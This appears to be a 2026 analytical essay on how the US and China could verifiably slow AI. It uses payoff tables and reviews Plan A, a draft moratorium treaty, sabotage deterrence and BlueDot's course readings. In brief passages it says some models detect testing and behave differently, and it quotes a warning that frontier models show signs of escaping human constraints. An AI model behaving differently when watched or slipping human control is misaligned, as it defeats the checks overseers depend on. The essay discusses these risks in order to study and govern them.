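*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the blogger josefely, uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country doesn't work. It is written mainly for readers who want slower AI because of job losses and similar worries. If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both countries race and get 1 when they could have had 3 by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's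 dilemma.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose both countries have agreed to slow down, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat then gets 1 instead of 4, so cheating is worth on average:

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 whenever *p* is above one third, so inspectors who catch half of all cheats would be good enough. But if winning were worth 20, they would have to catch almost 90%. A state may cheat under inspections that would protect an ordinary arms agreement if it expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) to make it permanently dominant.

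The payoffs themselves can also change, or leaders' beliefs about them. Suppose that any race, by one country or both, carries a 20% chance that someone loses control of an AI system, and that this leaves each country with −6. A country that races alone then gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, and the table becomes:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
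| United States races | 2, −1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each country now prefers to slow down if the other slows down, but still prefers to race if the other races. With these numbers, the United States should slow down if it thinks the chance that China will too is more than about 44%. The outcome now depends on whether the countries trust each other, whereas trust made no difference to the best choice before anyone considered the danger.

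### From Chinese strategy to rival plans

In 2021 the unit mostly covered China's AI capabilities and its leaders' aims. In the core readings, Jeffrey Ding divides "national AI capabilities" into scientific inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry, and the subfields of AI, since a country can lead in one and trail in another. Gregory Allen draws on meetings to assess how Chinese leaders see AI's value for the economy and national security. Articles on cooperating over safety were optional. The unit could help readers estimate the payoffs in an AI race, but it included little on how to change them.

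BlueDot turned to remedies in 2023, assigning 100 minutes of reading on non-proliferation and 100 on international agreements. According to *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, participants read an overview of AI in various countries, an article on the competition for skilled workers, and BlueDot's own case studies of past technology agreements. Only one reading in the eight study weeks names China in its title, and it is a careers guide. The two remedies conflict, because a policy that keeps chips and talent from a rival gives the rival less reason to sign an agreement that would preserve its disadvantage.

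BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 unit on proposals briefly surveyed a range of them, allowing an average of about 16 minutes for each main reading. Subjects ranged from international institutions to *A Narrow Path*, which proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. Readings on the "governance divide" and the Global South were optional, so participants could finish the unit without considering countries that have no frontier developers but would be affected by what other countries agreed.

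In 2026, participants study fewer proposals in more depth. BlueDot Impact gives them 50 minutes to read about Plan A, under which development continues with inspections, and Plan S, a moratorium. They trace how each plan is supposed to lead to a good outcome, compare the conditions for restarting or speeding up development, and ask what preparations both plans would require before a crisis. Because the same team wrote both plans and prefers Plan A, BlueDot also includes MIRI's treaty summary.

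### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, was an optional reading in 2023 and a main reading in 2024–25. It describes four bodies that governments could create separately or together.

| Body | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The science is young, and governments may politicise it |
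| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | Important countries may stay out |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Dangerous abilities may spread too |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and model access to study safety | It may draw researchers away from the companies, which may also refuse access |

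Four measures would each change a different part of the payoff table. A commission could persuade both governments that racing is riskier than they thought. A governance organisation could make cheating easier to detect. Shared access to advanced AI would make staying in an agreement more valuable. Safety research could reduce the chance of losing control, which is good in itself but also makes racing more attractive.

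A commission can start with whichever countries are willing, and the *International AI Safety Report* already serves much of its purpose. The governance organisation is the only one of the four institutions that would have to catch countries that break the rules. It could do little about the race if the United States or China refused to join, and the newer plans are mostly attempts to work out why both might agree.

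### Plan A

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says the plan has four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

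The United States and China have to agree first, and other countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain join later. Each country regulates its own companies but can check what the others are doing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote parts of the scenario, argues that China might sign because its leaders share some American fears about the speed of change, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

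To catch cheating, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

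Development continues under a limit on AI capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres, and use them for alignment research. The deal also has to cover economic growth. In one example from *Introducing Plan A*, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%. If they start out equal, then after ten years the American economy is larger by a factor of:

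(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9

In the scenario, countries limit growth to one doubling a year because China would have little reason to keep a deal that left it far behind.

By then the world would also have many more chips than in 2029, and if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the one it had prevented. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can ensure that data centres built since the deal are destroyed if it collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches controlled by the rival. Another idea is to build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would not start a world war.

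Plan A's supporters expect any agreement to weaken over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. One of the plan's authors puts the chance that the deal ends or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%. If that risk stayed constant, a ten-year deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting without serious impairment, though better AI might help stabilise it. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

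*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the more basic objection that inspections cannot save a deal that one side considers worse than no deal. In the original payoff table, slowing down together gives each country 3 instead of 1. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, China might value the deal at 0.5 and refuse it however good the inspections were. Terms that satisfied China might be unacceptable to Washington. Chinese leaders could also fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

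In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A accepts that the proposal is "relatively structureless" but calls it a significant improvement over the status quo. That may well be true if both governments adopt it, but it does not show that there are terms both would accept. This gap seems to be the weakest part of the case for the plan.

### Plan S and the draft treaty

Under Plan S, governments first halt frontier development. In Plan A's preferred version of Plan S, the halt lasts at least three to five years, and developers then build stronger systems more slowly than under Plan A. One author prefers Plan A mainly because agreements weaken over time. If either deal ended after three years, Plan A would already have produced useful safety research with the help of capable AI, while Plan S would have gained time but produced much less research.

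People who prefer Plan S answer that a simple rule is easier to keep. Under Plan A, officials have to judge repeatedly whether the next system is safe, and a company or minister with a lot to gain may persuade them to approve a dangerous one. A ban gives them fewer chances to make that mistake. So the choice depends a good deal on whether governments are more likely to abandon an agreement or to approve a dangerous system under it.

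MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for a moratorium. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing models.

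Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the prohibited level:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

Limits on chips would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. If their efficiency triples each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is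 probably still the hardest part to verify, because inspectors cannot see what a researcher is thinking about.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, but the treaty needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by those two alone would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Against countries that refuse, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could later disrupt their projects by other means. The treaty could fail because of a country outside it or a secret project run by a member state. It also leaves existing chips in place, so a government that openly broke the treaty could move quickly. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building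 measures.

They accept that tracking AI chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they expect power to become even more concentrated without a treaty, with perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would live under surveillance for a long time before getting the benefit.

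Both plans need monitoring technology that is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private computations. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026) describes a small group of engineers still working on the technology. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow more of the world's computing to stay on during a pause.

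Work on these tools would be a good answer to BlueDot's question about what both plans need before a crisis. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a first step that requires no treaty. Companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, he expects a slowdown in one country to slow the other. If he is right, a country that slows down alone would lose less than the payoff table suggests.

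### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence that rival states could practice without signing a treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

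A rival has a reason to sabotage the project whether it would succeed or fail, because success could leave the rival at the winner's mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. Spies would first have to discover the project. Sabotage could then range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that keeping it stable takes work. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

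In the original payoff table, sabotage works much like inspection. If it pushes the racing state's payoff back down to 1, rivals have to discover and stop more than a third of bids for dominance to make restraint the better choice. If they discover 60% of bids and stop half of those, they stop only 30% overall, and a bid for dominance is still slightly better than restraint.

BlueDot Impact also thinks the theory roughly fits the world, but warns that the red lines are unclear, that observing a rival's project is extremely difficult, and that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security has to be good enough to keep AI systems from terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see and damage the work. Their comparison of four possible futures rates the danger that would remain in each:

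| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour a halt. Its low risk scores follow partly from how they define it, and they list the difficulty of achieving it separately, as a drawback. Their high rating for the risk of war under mutual sabotage is easier to accept, even though they criticise the idea, because the strategy relies on states being willing to attack each other's property.

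*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A the two sides would agree beforehand on what to destroy and when. A government whose data centre was disabled would then know why and be less likely to mistake the damage for the start of a war.

### Whether there is a race

BlueDot Impact introduces MAIM with the claim that states will race and that no proposal that assumes otherwise will work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an optional reading in the course, disputes this, calling the race narrative poorly supported and partly self-fulfilling. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way.

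In the payoff tables, leaders who ignore the risk of catastrophe do better by racing whatever they believe about the other side, so hearing a different story about it would not change their decision. Leaders who take a 20% risk seriously should slow down if they think the other side probably will. But if American officials in this second group keep hearing that China is certain to race, they will race too, and Chinese officials who see this will conclude the same about America.

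American policy is some evidence that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the plan calls for a global AI arms race and seeks unchallenged American dominance. Evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is harder to find. Its largest AI sites are small by American standards, although export controls may explain that better than a lack of ambition.

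One reply is that American companies would still compete hard with each other even if China had no AI industry. *AI 2040* argues that whichever company wins is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself for safety. Another reply is that a rival can be dangerous without meaning to race. China's best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so the United States could lose its lead during a long pause, whatever Beijing intends. A third is that a false story about a race can become true. If both governments have spent years preparing for a race, a diplomat in 2027 has to deal with a real one.

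These replies answer the claim that the evidence is thin better than the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. Someone who accepts all three replies can still think that officials should stop describing AI as a contest one country must win, because such language makes an agreement harder to reach.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a core reading in the same unit as Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay, explains that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 works through standards and evaluations rather than statute. This is useful for future negotiators to know, because two countries might agree more easily on a test than on a law. The 2021 readings on China were mostly about its strength and strategy, so the emphasis has moved towards its concerns about AI risks.

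More recent evidence suggests that some of those fears resemble the course's own. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post.

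The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger. It is weaker evidence of what agreements they would sign, because a warning requires no concessions and may help China claim a larger role in writing the rules. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much more convincing. Still, in the game with a 20% risk of catastrophe, even a modest increase in trust can change the best choice.

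### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, the two leaders whose agreement matters most. The public agreements and proposals that followed in November came from elsewhere.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts could help with an event like the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than one company. But the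 call does nothing to change the incentive to race, because it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and the two main competitors, the United States and China, did not sign.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The governance organisation is the closest match to his proposal among Ho and colleagues' four bodies. The UN can include the countries that BlueDot left to optional readings in 2024–25, but it would struggle to impose a rule on the United States or China because both have a veto in the Security Council.

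Britain proposes to work through the G20, which includes both countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. This order is consistent with another of BlueDot's core readings, in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discusses what Britain can do internationally through its AI Security Institute without new legislation.

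Burnham's list looks a little like the early stage of MIRI's draft treaty, which also begins with transparency, so a supporter of Plan A, Plan S or that treaty could back the compact without giving up the larger plan. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the text until it resembled the Paris Call. Independent checks are probably the part most worth defending in the negotiations, because a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down has little reason to slow down itself.

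## Policy ideas taken from outside the alignment community

Governments were negotiating weapons inspections and licensing dangerous technologies long before anyone drafted a treaty on superintelligence, and people in the alignment community looked for older work they could use. In July 2021, a researcher who posts as MichaelA asked for recommendations in a forum thread, *Books and lecture series relevant to AI governance?* MichaelA expected many of the best resources to come from fields larger and older than AI governance, such as information security, espionage, the semiconductor industry and treaty enforcement. The suggestions included books on autonomous weapons and on how European rules spread to other countries, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 study of bargaining and deterrence.

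MichaelA wanted material that would help people understand and reduce existential risk from AI. The fields on the list did not include civil rights law or labour economics.

It is hard to say how much the courses took from outside the alignment community, because a reading's author, funder and central idea may have different origins. For example, an independent author may have a funder close to the community, or an author from the community may use an idea from nuclear diplomacy. It helps to consider the three separately.

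### Who wrote the readings

The count below is original and covers 35 core readings from each of two courses. The 2023 readings are those in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* for the seven weeks before career advice. The 2026 readings are those on BlueDot's open pages for the first five units. A text that BlueDot assigns twice is counted once.

| Author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 7 | 0 |
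| Others in the alignment community | 20 | 15 |
| AI companies, or their staff as a group | 2 | 4 |
| Current or former CSET researchers | 2 | 2 |
| Clearly outside these groups | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed or hard to place | 0 | 9 |

BlueDot and the rest of the alignment community wrote 27 of the 35 readings (77%) in 2023 and at least 15 (43%) in 2026. The 2026 share is probably higher, because some of the nine readings that are hard to classify come partly from the community. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for instance, has three authors, only one of whom is an AI safety researcher. Counting all nine as community work would raise the 2026 share to 69%. Counting three of the academics on the 2023 list as outsiders would lower that year's share to 69% too, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The clearest change is that BlueDot stopped assigning its own texts.

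Outside writers also had a different role in 2023, when none of the four was included to propose a policy. Three made videos about how neural networks or ChatGPT work, and the fourth wrote a news article about AI agents.

Three of the five outside texts in 2026 are about open-weight models. BlueDot Impact assigns a paper by Kapoor and others on "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by search engines or older models. It also assigns a Stanford analysis of Chinese open models and an essay on how far open models trail closed ones. The other two are Michael Nielsen's essay and the *International AI Safety Report*.

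### Who paid, and the case of CSET

Funding is harder to trace than authorship because a writer's salary, a research project and the institute that publishes it may all have different donors, and reading lists rarely include this information.

Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote four of the 35 core readings for 2023, both worked at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder of the alignment community. Many other authors worked at organisations it had supported, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. BlueDot was also a grantee, although on its 2024 page, *AI Governance Course*, it described itself as "entirely philanthropically funded" and named no donor.

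CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown University, shows why a paper's funding and authorship should be considered separately. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to launch CSET in 2019, and the centre might not have existed without that money. A year later, CSET published the "AI triad" paper by Ben Buchanan, a specialist in cybersecurity and statecraft. The paper's idea came from national security, and Buchanan was not writing for the alignment community. MichaelA recommended a later book by Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, noting that it did not take an existential-risk perspective.

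CSET's founding grant does not show that the donor chose its conclusions. In the CSET report that BlueDot assigned in 2026, Mina Narayanan and colleagues question the assumptions behind proposals that many people in the alignment community support. The grant probably had more influence on which questions were studied by a well-staffed centre. Even independent-minded researchers at CSET work within its focus on security and emerging technology, and there was no $55 million centre for AI and labour law.

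### Which fields the ideas came from

The same 70 readings look different when sorted by the field of their central idea.

| Field | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, and the future of advanced AI | 14 | 14 |
| Machine learning, cryptography and open software | 6 | 2 |
| National security and technological competition | 5 | 4 |
| Arms control and international relations | 3 | 5 |
| Industrial safety and regulation | 3 | 6 |
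| Company structure, general policy and news | 4 | 4 |

Eleven of the readings in 2023 and 15 in 2026 drew on ideas from national security, arms control and industrial safety. BlueDot or others in the alignment community wrote nine of the 11 in 2023, and people who had worked at CSET wrote the other two. The courses mostly relied on their own community to explain these ideas. For example, BlueDot taught the history of arms agreements through case studies by its own staff.

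Having people from the alignment community teach policy ideas from other fields can work well, because they know which parts of nuclear history a newcomer to AI needs. The risk is that participants never hear from a weapons inspector or an aviation regulator who thinks the comparison with AI is poor.

Some ideas do not fit neatly into any row of the table. *Radical Optionality*, a core reading in 2026, compares leaving AI to the market with the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. The objection to markets is that companies underinvest in safety when competitors are moving fast and other people would bear much of the harm. This objection comes from economics, while the precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy. The essay's title suggests a third source, the economic theory that it is worth paying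 to keep a choice open. But the problem it addresses, that transformative AI may or may not arrive soon, comes from the alignment community itself. The table lists the essay under general policy, though it could reasonably have gone in the first row.

### The AI triad

Buchanan's paper was the first core reading in 2023, so participants read about a framework for American national security strategy before anything about catastrophic risk. BlueDot's podcast notes describe the paper's triad as algorithms, data and compute, the three inputs that power machine learning. A system uses computing power to run algorithms that learn from data.

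The triad is useful to policymakers because each input suggests a different action. A government that cares most about algorithms will try to attract researchers, perhaps by making visas easier to get. If it cares most about data, it may open public records or restrict what companies can collect. If it cares most about compute, it can subsidise chips or block their sale to a rival. Arguing for compute governance requires thinking of computing power as a separate input, which beginners learn to do from the triad. Sastry and colleagues used the same three inputs, plus talent, when they rated how easily governments could control each one.

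The triad also reflects an American point of view, since Buchanan wrote it to help the United States plan its strategy. Several of the 2023 readings on the inputs share that perspective, including one on winning the competition for skilled workers. In 2024–25, BlueDot assigned CSET's *The Policy Playbook*, which covers tensions between promoting innovation, slowing adversaries down, and deploying technology safely, according to the BlueDot Impact (2024) podcast notes. Those tensions are useful for an American official to consider, but a Kenyan official might start with whether the country will have any access to the technology.

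Treating data as an input can also obscure the rights of the people it comes from. A medical record can help train a model, but it also belongs to a patient who may have legal rights over it. Someone who learns about data only through the triad will think about how much of it a country has, and may not ask whether anyone agreed to its use.

### The nuclear analogy

Besides its case studies of past technology agreements, BlueDot Impact assigned "The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI" in 2024–25. Many of the 2026 readings on treaties and deterrence also start from nuclear history.

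The most literal version is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) by Haydn Belfield, a lead author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues. It proposes AI versions of two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. In Belfield's version, an international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips.

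The comparison between AI and nuclear technology works best for chips, which inspectors can count much as they count stocks of enriched uranium. Both technologies have civilian and military uses. In both cases, each side fears that its rival has a secret programme, which gives it a reason to accept inspections if the other does too.

It works much less well for the models themselves:

- **Copying.** A stolen warhead is missing from somewhere, but the owner of a stolen model still has the original, and the thief can make more copies.
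- **The amount needed.** The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that amount fairly stable. Algorithms improve. If the uranium requirement fell by a factor of three each year, the lower of the estimates for AI training, then after five years a bomb would need only 25 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.1 kilograms, and the inspection system would be close to useless.
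- **Civilian value.** Few civilian businesses need highly enriched uranium, but hospitals, banks and film studios all use AI chips.
- **Who builds it.** Governments ran the programmes that built nuclear weapons. Private companies build frontier AI, often with investors and customers in many countries, so two governments could agree on a limit and still have to impose it on companies that oppose it.
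- **Shared belief in the danger.** After Hiroshima nobody had to argue that atomic bombs destroy cities. Experts still disagree about how AI could cause a comparable disaster.

The NPT is also a politically awkward precedent for an AI treaty. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and many countries complain that the five have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. A treaty that let two or three countries keep the best AI models would repeat that division for a technology with much greater economic value.

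The nuclear analogy led the courses to pay more attention to physical inputs and a small number of powerful states. It supports studying chip inspections, but it gives little reason to expect non-proliferation to last and is little help once a model is on the internet.

### Aircraft, medicines and laboratories

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must apply for a licence and convince a regulator that the reactor is safe. Aviation and medicine work in a similar way, and Anderljung and colleagues used such examples in 2023 to argue that AI licences would be less unusual than they sounded. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance practices, also compares licensing for AI developers, or for particular training runs, to licensing in other high-risk industries.

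Even the title of the AI Safety Fundamentals primer, on "industrial-scale" AI development, encourages readers to compare AI development to a large factory. Government inspection seems normal in that light, whereas regulation looks hopeless and intrusive if AI is seen as a program that a student can write at home.

The main idea the courses borrowed was a different burden of proof. Buyers of ordinary software generally accept it as it is and wait for the company to fix faults, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers. In 2024–25 BlueDot offered an optional reading on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already write safety cases.

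People can take different policies from the same industries. In a scorecard of AI safety proposals, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, distinguishes binding standards, like those for food, cars and aircraft, from self-regulation. It compares its own proposal with Anthropic's scaling policy. Both use four AI safety levels, a format Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the institute's proposal, developers would immediately pause AI that does not meet the standard. Under Anthropic's policy, as the scorecard describes it, development could continue while the company itself judged the safeguards good enough. The laboratory comparison does not show which approach is better, although laboratory scientists usually cannot waive the rules themselves.

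Methods from safety engineering are more useful when people apply them in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* turns risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria for company policies. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A reader can use such a list to notice, for example, that a company has a test for biological risk but has not decided who must act on a bad result.

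The analogy with aircraft licensing fails on measurement. Designers of large passenger aircraft aim for a catastrophic failure rate below about one in a billion flight hours, and they can support that figure with tests of individual parts and decades of accident records. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for a frontier model. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft parts. For now, a licence for a frontier model would mostly certify that the developer had looked hard for problems, rather than that the model met a known standard, as an aircraft licence does.

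The 2023 core list had nobody writing mainly as a safety engineer, although specialists who could have taught the subject were available. For example, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York brings engineers together with doctors, lawyers and psychologists, and it published reflections on gaps in the AI safety debate in 2023.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

In 2024–25, the optional readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* also included the OECD's AI Principles and a summary of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Governments had already agreed to both sets of principles.

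The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and updated it in 2024. *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a summary of the original, describes five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments, none of them binding. By the 2024 update, 43 governments had agreed to follow the Recommendation. UNESCO's text, adopted in November 2021, is broader. According to the BlueDot Impact podcast notes, it has four core values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and 193 member states agreed to it. The OECD's database of national and international AI policies describes UNESCO's text as voluntary to implement and covering the whole life of an AI system.

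These texts cover much of what the courses otherwise lack. The OECD text opens with AI's possible effects on competition, jobs, inequality, democracy, privacy and security, which may differ within and between societies. Far more countries support the UNESCO text than any agreement on frontier AI.

Neither text changed BlueDot's course much, and neither is on the open reading lists for 2026. Leaving them out is defensible, since almost any government can endorse "inclusive growth" without changing a law, and participants learn more from a text that forces a choice. That argument is weaker for participants who may one day negotiate with the 191 countries other than the United States and China. Those countries have already endorsed a text that is about rights and development at least as much as catastrophe.

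### What the courses left out

None of the 70 core readings counted is mainly about discrimination, jobs, privacy, poorer countries or competition law, although some of the texts on open models discuss who gains power from such models.

BlueDot Impact covered more ideas from outside the alignment community in 2024–25. One core reading in Unit 2, by a member of BlueDot's staff, surveys existing and future risks. The unit's optional list has a literature review on AI, work and inequality, and the optional readings on proposals included material on the Global South.

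By 2026 the course had become narrower again. The FAQ on BlueDot Impact's course page includes a question about whether the course is about corporate AI governance or AI ethics. BlueDot answers that it covers frontier AI and AGI and "is not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies." BlueDot doesn't address ethics further there, but in a separate blog post it directs people interested in fairness to a different course. BlueDot also says that the course relies heavily on American examples but covers Britain, the European Union, China and international coordination as well.

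This use of words can confuse a newcomer. AI ethics usually means the study of how AI systems affect people, including whether they discriminate, invade privacy or leave nobody accountable. Many universities and companies would call part of that "AI governance". *Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance*, a guide for newcomers that recommends BlueDot's course, explains that it covers resources for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks. A reader who misses that note might think the field has little interest in harms such as an arrest based on a faulty face match.

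### Stanford and Harvard

General university courses offer a broader introduction. The syllabus for Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) combines law, computer science, communication and political science.

| Subject | BlueDot core readings, 2023 and 2026 | Stanford, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None mainly about it | A session |
| Privacy | None mainly about it | A session |
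| Labour and competition | None mainly about either | A session for the two together |
| Africa, India and Southeast Asia | None mainly about them | A session, with China |
| Compute and national security | Several | Two sessions |
| Evaluations and company policies | Several | Two sessions |

Stanford's course covers the large risks of AI as well as ethics. For the first session, students must read *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which is optional in BlueDot's 2026 course. For the session on American law, Persily and colleagues pair Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds with Lennart Heim's defence of them. They also assign Anthropic's scaling policy and an article on preparedness frameworks that BlueDot used in 2024–25.

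Their session on bias includes a kind of problem that BlueDot's participants might never see. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will commit another crime. In each of two groups of 100 people, it correctly identifies 80% of future offenders, and 80% of the people it flags do go on to offend. That sounds fair. But suppose 50 people in one group will offend, and 20 in the other:

| | Will offend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of non-offenders flagged |
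|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

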